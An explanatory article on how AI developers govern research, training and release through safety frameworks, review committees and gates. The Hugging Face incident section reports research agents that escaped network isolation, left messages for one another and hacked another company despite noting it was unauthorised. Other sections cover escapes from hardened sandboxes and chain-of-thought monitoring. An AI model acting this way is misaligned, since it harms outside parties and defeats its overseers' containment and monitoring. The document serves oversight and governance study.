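# Internal governance at AI developers: review boards, release gates and feedback from use

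## What internal governance at an AI developer consists of

Internal governance at an AI developer consists of the committees, sign-off procedures and monitoring systems that a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind uses to decide which research goes ahead, which models its staff may use and which models it releases. Companies set up most of these voluntarily. Since August 2025 the European Union has required some of them by law, and California has passed its own law.

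Internal governance usually centres on a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on severe risks. OpenAI's main one is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In such a policy, the company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, what protections it will add if it finds them, and under what conditions it will stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve such policies by the nonprofit evaluator METR, gives their purpose as keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. A footnote in the March 2025 edition adds that there is no consensus on what level is acceptable, so each company has to decide for itself.

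### One model, from idea to public use

A research team's idea for a better way to train a language model must go through several stages before it reaches the public. At each stage, the company can place a *gate*, a point at which work on a model may not proceed until a named person or body approves it.

The earliest gate can come at the proposal, before the team gets data and computing time. The next can come before a training run begins or partway through it, since a model's abilities change during training. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI wants to build towards documentation that amounts to a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based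 argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of this kind in August to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cybersecurity test.

The next stage is *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Staff may have the model write code or run experiments, sometimes with access to the company's own systems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways a model can do harm at this stage: employees can misuse it, outsiders can steal it, and the model can take harmful actions by itself. All three can happen before public release,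 so a gate placed only at that point comes too late to prevent them.

Developers often release a model in steps. In a limited release, the company gives the model to selected testers or customers, or offers it only through an interface that the company controls and can close. General release follows. Reasoning at a release gate usually starts from a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or further review. *Safeguards* are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, running software that detects misuse, monitoring accounts or restricting access. The risk that remains with these in place is the *residual risk*, and the company decides at the gate whether to accept it. Some companies also consider *marginal risk*, the risk their model adds to what other developers' models already pose. It can be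 small even for a very dangerous model if a rival has already released something similar. At release, the developer normally publishes a *system card*, which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, test results can change when a model needs safeguards. A model that reaches the "High" level in a category of danger needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

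Monitoring begins at release and can lead to a model going through a release gate again. A company may change what a released model can do by giving it new tools or more computing power for each answer. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, says that if a deliberate change undermines the earlier finding that a model's risks were acceptable, the developer must complete a new assessment before offering the changed model on the market.

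The Code also provides for "trigger points", at which a developer runs quick evaluations, for example after a certain amount of time or training computation. A trigger point requires somebody to look at the model but, unlike a gate, lets work continue in the meantime without anyone's approval. Of the twelve policies in METR's December 2025 comparison, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Six companies had both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere had neither. These commitments may not be gates in the strict sense, because a company can promise to stop without naming the person who must approve continuing.

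### Five powers

Several bodies usually have a part in the decision at a gate. It helps to separate five powers that they may hold.

A body with only a right to *be informed* receives reports before or after the decision and has no formal part in making it. A body that *advises* gives its opinion beforehand, but the decision-maker may reject it. If a body must *approve* a plan, the plan cannot go ahead until the body agrees. If a body has a *veto*, the plan goes ahead unless the body objects, often within a set time. A body may also be able to *reverse* a decision someone else has made, for instance by ordering the company to withdraw a model.

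If a release needs a committee's approval, it waits when the committee is overworked or divided, whereas if the committee only has a veto, the release goes ahead unless the committee acts. Reversal can come too late. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. It also cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once other people have downloaded them.

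A governance body's name does not establish what authority it has. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a "Frontier Risk Council". *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, a Bloomberg news item (Coulton, 2025), described it as an advisory group that would bring experienced cyber defenders into close collaboration with the company's teams, although its name suggests a body that rules on risks.

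OpenAI's release procedure divides the powers among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then assesses the residual risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions". This wording doesn't specify what oversight involves, which could be anything from receiving a summary afterwards to overturning the release. Although the advisory group only makes recommendations about releases, it has the power to approve the threat models, the descriptions of how a model might lead to severe harm, on which OpenAI bases its thresholds,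 according to a passage of the framework that METR quotes.

A body can also influence decisions it has no formal power over. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, points out that a board of directors can replace the chief executive, block a strategic partnership or set up new oversight bodies. Directors who are only informed about a release therefore have other ways to influence it. But they have to know that something is wrong, and most outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on information from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

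### The three lines of defence

The three lines of defence model is an attempt to deal with that dependence by dividing up responsibility for risk. It spread through banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed it. The first line consists of the teams whose work creates a risk, and they are responsible for managing it. The second line supports those teams, monitors them and challenges their judgement. The third line is *internal audit*, a function inside the company that checks its controls independently and reports to the board. The board sits above the three lines, delegates to management, and uses internal audit to get information that does not pass through management first.

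Schuett worked out who would fill each role at an AI company, and the EU Code later set out four responsibilities that closely match the scheme.

| Role | Task | Who holds it at an AI company | Term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Do the work and manage its risks | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief scientific or technology officer | Ownership |
| Second line | Support, monitor and challenge the first line | Risk management, legal and compliance teams | Support and monitoring |
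| Third line | Check the first two lines independently | Internal audit | Assurance |
| Governing body | Oversee management | The board or one of its committees | Oversight |

Safety teams are hard to place in this scheme. A team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is helping to build the product, so it belongs in the first line. A team that tests whether those refusals hold up, and reports to someone who can delay the release, is doing second-line work. When the same people do both, they are checking their own work. Schuett observed that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could take on second-line duties but rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he thought companies should arguably avoid giving them those duties. A developer can satisfy the Code's safety chapter on this point by putting support and monitoring under an executive who does not also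 run research or product development.

Schuett found no high-quality studies, in any industry, of whether the three lines of defense model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit by itself: in a survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The criticisms of the model that Schuett collected apply easily to AI. One is that responsibility is shared, and "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Another is that people in the first line have often had incentives to put profit before caution. People in the second line may lack the expertise to challenge them, or work so closely with them that they come to share their appetite for risk. The second line may also not notice that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

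Internal audit, the third line in the three lines of defense model, has been the least developed of the three at AI developers. In 2022 Schuett saw no public sign that any of them had adopted the model. The big technology companies had internal auditors, who often neglected the societal risks of AI, and medium-sized research labs usually had no internal audit team. Three years later Gomez and colleagues found that developers were paying for outside tests of particular dangerous capabilities and for security certificates. They saw little evidence that anyone was providing the same assurance about governance, including whether companies complied with their own safety frameworks.

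### How safety frameworks developed

In the 2010s, internal governance of AI mostly consisted of voluntary ethics principles and ethics boards such as Microsoft's Aether Committee. These could shape discussion inside a company, but a principle such as fairness does not by itself specify which test result must stop a release.

Safety frameworks were meant to supply that. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. OpenAI's first version dates from December 2023, according to its progress report for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). In May 2024, at the Seoul AI summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies in March 2025 and the same twelve in December, along with similar documents from IBM and Samsung.

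Legal requirements took effect while companies were still revising these documents. EU rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. As a result, OpenAI now has two overlapping documents. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, and in May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations.

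### Which risks the frameworks cover

Three dangers come up most often in the policies METR compared: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI development. Meta's policy covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The policy of Cohere, which sells to businesses, includes malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

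Most frameworks, however, focus on very large-scale harm. The definition in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The lists of risks also change. In METR's March 2025 table, OpenAI's framework covered persuasion. By December, OpenAI had rewritten the framework and the table no longer listed persuasion. The risk returned in 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. A risk can therefore appear in a framework without much affecting the decision at the release gate.

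Privacy breaches, biased decisions about individuals and bad medical advice mostly fall outside developers' safety frameworks, although they are far more common than catastrophes. Companies deal with them through usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model, and through product and legal review. A model can stay below every capability threshold in its developer's framework and still have serious problems of this kind.

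## Committees that review research, publications and sensitive uses

Some companies also review projects one at a time, because capability thresholds miss most of these everyday harms. A team describes what it wants to build and whom that could hurt, and reviewers outside the team decide what must change before the work continues. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program has reviewed projects this way since 2017.

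### Microsoft's sensitive-uses review

According to Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, employees anywhere in the company must report an AI system if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. This would include a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare, a safety alarm in a factory, or cameras in public spaces that could restrict the right of assembly. The duty covers work for customers as well as Microsoft's own products, so a salesperson may have to file a report.

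Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook the company has since rewritten, required teams to answer a set of prompts in an impact assessment to help them spot sensitive uses. It also required them to check their systems again at least once a year.

Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how the company handles a report of a sensitive use. The report goes to a local "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who links colleagues with the central governance teams. The champ gathers the facts with the project team and the company's Office of Responsible AI, assesses the likely effects on individuals and society, and looks for past cases that already settle the question. If there is no precedent, or the case needs more expertise, the champ takes it to a working group of the Aether Committee. Hard cases can go to Aether itself, which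 advises the senior leadership team. The leadership team decides cases that are both novel and high-impact. Microsoft's transparency reports mention a Sensitive Uses Panel instead of the working group. The panel's members are staff from research, policy and engineering who know about human rights, social science, privacy or security.

The training page also describes a law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The working group refused to support the traffic stops because it thought the technology was too immature for a setting where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. The agency dropped the idea after Microsoft explained the problem, though it could still have gone to another supplier. For the prison uses, the reviewers allowed a trial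 version on the condition that people kept control over the system. The agency also had to train its staff, exchange feedback with Microsoft, and come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

Reviewers can require changes to a product instead of refusing it outright. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives the example of Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team made the tool run only when a radiologist calls it up, and made it impossible to file a draft in a patient's record without the radiologist's review and sign-off. Microsoft first tried the tool with more than 100 radiologists, on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits.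 These acceptance rates are better evidence that the tool is useful than that it is safe, because a radiologist who trusted it too much would also accept its drafts unchanged. Microsoft lists over-reliance among the risks that its health reviews often focus on.

It isn't entirely clear how far the reviewers' conclusions bind a team. The training page refers to "advice" and to teams that reviewers "advised" not to proceed, while the 2025 report says that a review ends in requirements, which often go beyond the company's ordinary rules. In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a reporting scheme for AI developers, Microsoft also describes a list of "restricted uses", on which its Office of Responsible AI sets limits before individual cases come up.

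The caseload has grown quickly. Microsoft received 300 submissions in 2023. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, and over 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% of the latest cases involved agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) or similarly autonomous systems. Nearly 30% involved systems Microsoft had built for particular customers. One of the agents was Copilot Cowork, which can send emails and manage calendars. It must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission, and it refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance.

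Over the same twelve months, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through a separate pre-release review, compared with more than 1,300 in 2024. To handle this volume, Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions, and software then sends them the requirements that fit. A team that misunderstands its own product, or describes it too favorably, may therefore get lighter requirements than it should. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to this step. All these figures count submissions, so they don't show how often reviewers refused a project or how many sensitive uses went unreported.

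Google organises its reviews around launches. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves the release of models. Applications built on those models go through central expert risk reviews and several forums of their own. The report also mentions more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which a team tried to make Google's products produce harmful content, but these are tests and are not comparable with Microsoft's case counts. Reviewing at launch is easy to arrange because every product has a launch, but by then the team has usually chosen its data and design.

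### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The most closely studied review of this kind is run by a university and takes place much earlier, before researchers receive funding. American universities have institutional review boards, which protect the people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, and many decline to review AI projects that involve no human subjects. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the Ethics and Society Review, which they set up at Stanford to fill this gap. Researchers cannot receive a grant from a large AI funding programme there until they have completed a review of their project's risks to society.

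Applicants send a statement of a page or more with their grant proposal. The first part describes the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The second part sets out principles for reducing those risks and how the applicants have built them into the design. The organisers added the second part because researchers in early rounds tended to name a problem and then argue that it was unlikely.

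The funder first judges scientific merit and passes on only the proposals it wants to support. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, including one from the project's broad field and one from another discipline. They write comments and score their level of concern from 1 to 5, but applicants never see the scores. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. Some applicants only receive comments, while others must reply, sometimes over several rounds. The first comments are anonymous and the chairs handle later contact with applicants, to avoid conflict between panellists and their colleagues. The panel recommends and the funder decides, so the panel is advisory in the terms used earlier, although the funder releases no money until the review is finished.

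In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported every proposal. That could mean the panel was lenient, or that the process worked as intended, since its designers wanted to improve projects and saw rejection as a last resort. The cases give some support to both readings. One team planned an AI tutor that would learn to keep students enrolled over the long term. The panel pointed out that such a system could do well by concentrating on the students who were easiest to keep and neglecting those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to work with experts in educational equity throughout the project, and also committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present. A second team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive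 employer could use for surveillance. Its reply covered data protection during the study but not what might happen once somebody commercialised the technology. The panel accepted a promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants, and 23 replied. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if they had to. Overall, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those who had gone through further rounds. In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, only four interviewees could name something concrete they had changed, including one who had rewritten the main research question around privacy. Another thought the review could have changed the project, but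 had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

These numbers are small, and they measure what researchers thought of the process. Nobody measured their attitudes beforehand, there was no comparison group, and a few had applied to the programme because it included the review. The panel's written comments provide stronger evidence. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned, though it is unknown whether this avoided any harm.

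By November 2024 the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common risk was bias, in 80% of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse, in 61%. If no feasible safeguard is enough, the panel tells the researchers why it thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risk, and then informs the funder.

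### From a university to a company

Companies could most easily adopt Stanford's practice of making review a condition of getting a resource that people need. A condition on funding reaches everyone who applies, including those who don't care enough to use a voluntary checklist or attend office hours. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could attach a similar condition to new staff positions or interns. Computing time seems even better suited to an AI developer, because large experiments can't run without it. Keeping reviewers' first comments anonymous, as Stanford does, should also work in a company, and may matter more there because a reviewer might later want to join the team under review.

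The reviewers' independence is harder to reproduce at a company. A Stanford historian who objects to a medical project loses nothing if the project fails, whereas a company's reviewers are employees whose salaries and shares depend partly on releasing products. A company's refusal is harder to get around than the Stanford panel's, though. A professor can take a rejected proposal to another funder, but an employee who needs the company's data and computers can't take it elsewhere.

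Stanford's faculty could meet to discuss the difficult proposals because the panel reviewed only 41 in its first year. Microsoft had nearly 2,500 releases in twelve months, or about 48 a week, which is presumably why it relies on questionnaires, precedents and local champs. These save time, but they work best on cases that resemble earlier ones. The Stanford interviewees, by contrast, wanted more examples and specific questions, and one medical researcher said that the panel had not helped with the hardest part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

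### Publication as a separate gate

A research project can pass its first review and still produce something that should not be published in full. A paper may explain a dangerous method even if the company never sells a product based on it, and publication is very hard to undo. Publication is therefore a separate gate, where the company can, for example, publish the findings but hold back the code, data or model.

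Some scientific conferences, including the machine learning conference NeurIPS, have asked authors to discuss the ethics of their work when they submit a paper. Bernstein and colleagues object that such requirements come only at the end, after researchers have settled their data and methods. This is a good reason to add an earlier review, but the later one is still needed because reviewers can't assess results that don't exist yet.

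Researchers at Stanford proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that other people could use it to find poisons. They offered to publicise the tool's intended uses and to monitor how people used it, but the panel reviewing the project wanted them to do more. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel, which began work on a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Microsoft faces similar questions when it reviews scientific research tools such as MatterGen, which generates designs for new materials. Its reviewers typically work out in detail how somebody could misuse the research, and base the safeguards on that.

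Researchers may also argue that their work adds little marginal risk. A Stanford team working on satellite-style remote sensing wrote that authoritarian states could already collect enough data to build surveillance models, so its own work would add little. The panel replied that this assumed such users would find other datasets more attractive, but it passed the project without requiring an answer. This is probably the hardest claim for a publication reviewer to check, because it depends on what strangers already have and would prefer to use.

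### Harm to the public and embarrassment to the company

In the Stanford survey, 73% of respondents agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, including everyone who had gone through further rounds. One engineer described setting aside two hours to think of bad uses of the team's technology, to avoid being "embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms".

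Fear of embarrassment was useful there because the embarrassing thing was the harm itself. In a company, harm and embarrassment don't always go together. A slight bias spread over a million decisions may do a lot of damage without ever making the news, and a reviewer who is mainly worried about headlines has little reason to stop it. The opposite happens when a company's own researchers find a serious flaw in a product it sells. Publishing the finding would help customers but hurt the company, so a reviewer whose job is to protect the company will want to delay it or tone it down, and can justify doing so as responsible review.

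Outsiders usually can't tell which motive decided a case. Microsoft said it refused to provide face recognition for traffic stops because of the danger to people the system misidentified. I see no reason to doubt this, but the refusal also kept Microsoft out of any scandal over a wrongful arrest.

What reviewers demand is a better guide to whether a review protects people outside the company than the reasons they give. Requests for another experiment, a safeguard or the removal of a dangerous detail protect outsiders, but requests for gentler wording about the company's own product do not, unless the original wording was wrong. Another useful test is whether the reviewers would have raised the same objection to a paper about a competitor's model.

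Stanford's panellists use written questions about a project's risks, the researchers' principles for reducing them and the resulting design. None of the questions concerns the university's reputation. A company could easily copy this by giving legal and reputational objections to a different reviewer, who would have to label them as such in writing.

### Outside ethics boards

Two well-known attempts to address this conflict of interest by bringing in outsiders ended badly. In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on questions such as face recognition and fairness. Employees petitioned for the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council little more than a week after announcing it,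 saying it could not function as the company had wanted.

Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board that lasted three years. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned.

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, divides the problem into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. Google's council failed over its membership before it gave any advice. A company that wants board members with opposing political views needs to decide how it will choose them, and on what grounds it would remove one, before it publishes their names. Axon's problem was its board's responsibilities and powers. Members could give advice, but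 their advice was of little use if management could announce a product before asking for it.

A right to see certain plans before the company committed to them would have helped Axon's board, even without a veto. The power to make binding decisions would help more, though it makes the choice of members more contentious and gives the company a reason to define the board's remit narrowly. Without either, members who disagree can do little except resign publicly, which they can do only once. Google's current AGI Futures Council, which considers the long-term risks and opportunities of highly capable AI, avoids the dispute over outsiders by drawing its members from senior management and the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google says the council offers perspectives and recommendations, while the Launch Review forum has the power to approve a model's release.

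## Checks during training and before internal use

Google's Launch Review forum considers a model when it is nearly ready for customers. By then the company has trained and tested the model, and its staff may already be using it. Any of these steps can cause harm. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so a gate at public release would not have applied to it.

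### Why a release gate comes too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares the usual practice of testing a model shortly before release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because the main risk is to the buyer, but an AI model can do harm before it is released. METR wrote that the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its own earlier work, had focused on testing before release.

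A model in development can also be less safe than the version customers get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that it may not have finished its safety and alignment training, which is meant to make it behave as its developers intend. OpenAI has given two further reasons for strict controls at this stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Researchers sometimes run much larger set-ups than the public does, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI combined to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and a training run involves a huge number of actions that nobody looks at individually.

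Staff also use internal models to build the next ones. A model may generate training data or grade another model's answers, and both can pass an unnoticed fault on to its successor. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model and undo the effects, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls the governance of internal deployment a blind spot. It starts from the premise that companies will use their most advanced systems before anyone else can. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is particularly worried that a company could hand much of its AI research to a misaligned model and lose control of the result, or gain abilities that nobody outside knew about and use them to gather power. An internal committee might prevent the loss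 of control, but it probably couldn't do much to stop the company from gathering power, because it would answer to the people who were gaining it. Outsiders would therefore need a way to find out what the company was running.

When *AI Behind Closed Doors* came out, the argument for checking models before internal use was mainly about future systems, but fifteen months later OpenAI had a real case to explain.

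### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the company began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents, each on its own task, and for many tasks OpenAI had cut them off from the internet and from each other. The agents got round both restrictions and began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service.

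An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled the next warning, a service breakdown on 4 July, did not know about the messages. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the service and let cybersecurity tests resume. By 8 July the agents were online again.

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never answered 198 of them correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Instead, they searched for answers online, and from 10 July they used what they found to break into Hugging Face, where they gained control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised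 but went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company connected the two events the next day.

Several checks could have prevented this. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. It had a good reason, because it needs to know how well a model can attack before deciding on a release, and it learns little from a model that refuses. But the test was dangerous, and it apparently had no gate of its own. OpenAI had checked the *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which the agents worked, and relied on it to contain them.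 Afterwards it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the same kind of test ran with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT customers get.

The Preparedness Framework did not fill the gap, because its rule on safeguards during development applies only to models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model there. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, was also limited, barring further development only of models that still scored above "high" after OpenAI had applied its safeguards.

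OpenAI also had software that scans a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. The company ran these monitors on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on the ExploitGym tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible for a repeat of the same incident, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this one, and the next incident may be different.

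This kind of monitoring also depends on models continuing to reason in a form the software can follow. A letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, refers to a drop in how well monitors could follow the reasoning of Astra-class models. They wrote it after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff in the autumn of 2026.

The restart in July was perhaps the most avoidable failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have brought an earlier response. Naming a person to approve the restart would not have helped much unless someone also made sure that person knew what another team had seen in May.

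### What OpenAI stopped and changed

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first halted all work in its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It locked away the weights of the research model. It also held back its largest planned run and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Part of the reason was Astra, which OpenAI had judged on 7 August might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

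OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, the rule covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, so a company under pressure has a reason to leave some work unmonitored.

For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a significant change from July, when the tests resumed while important questions were still open.

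A smaller incident soon tested the new arrangements. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞. Monitoring software caught it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes, but stopping the work took much longer than the 30-minute rule would suggest. However, that rule applies only to the most serious alerts, and this may not have been one.

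OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company has since built for stopping research work. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to intervene, but it cannot shorten the time people take to decide. It is designed to stop the models if it breaks down itself.

OpenAI also rebuilt its containment and had its strongest models attack it. In October, the company reported that the models had found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Finding such holes in an exercise is much better than finding them in an incident, but the results are also a reason not to rely on containment alone.

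### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's September guidelines set out what the safety case for a training run should contain and who should review it. OpenAI concedes that these cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for Chinese investors, nevertheless describes a fairly definite procedure.

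The safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The evidence for alignment includes checks on the training data and on the software that grades the model's answers, and a search for tasks that would reward cheating. The company also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit them. Containment requires several layers of security, continual attempts to break them, and tamper-proof records of what agents do. The company's monitors must reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and each high-priority alert needs a response deadline.

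Someone other than the case's author then writes a dissent report, after looking for weaknesses in the argument and assessing the risk independently. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

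This is close to a complete gate, since it specifies the evidence, the reviewers and the conditions for stopping. Its weakness is that the named reviewers are not independent, because all of them are executives and most of them are responsible for research that the veto would delay. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets access to the case, but the guidelines do not give it a veto of its own.

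OpenAI also wants performance reviews to hold the executives in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for how any incident is handled. That should make them more careful, but it could also tempt them to play an incident down. This is why it matters that the records are tamper-proof and that the guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check the safety case.

The dissent report will be useful only if staff feel free to write a harsh one. Korbak and colleagues, one of whom had co-led OpenAI's safety case programme, wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They have an obvious stake, and acknowledge that there are other accounts of the events. But if they are right about the effect on colleagues, a developer could follow the procedure exactly and still get weak objections.

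### From the sandbox to employees' work

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the account from training to release. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. The table combines these stages with the September guidelines.

| Stage | Evidence required | Who decides | What stops the work |
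|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research, inside a sandbox | Safety case for the run, dissent report and the team's reply | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Detected internet access, an unacknowledged high-priority alert, or a finding that undermines the case |
| Internal deployment, outside the sandbox | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model; misuse classifiers in place | A safety review, which the Safety Advisory Group may check | Classifiers, automatic review of risky coding actions, and staff responding to alerts |
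| External deployment | Further safety tests, a look back at alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, outside testing | A safety review, which the Safety Advisory Group may check | Blocking of dangerous requests, and action against users after investigation |

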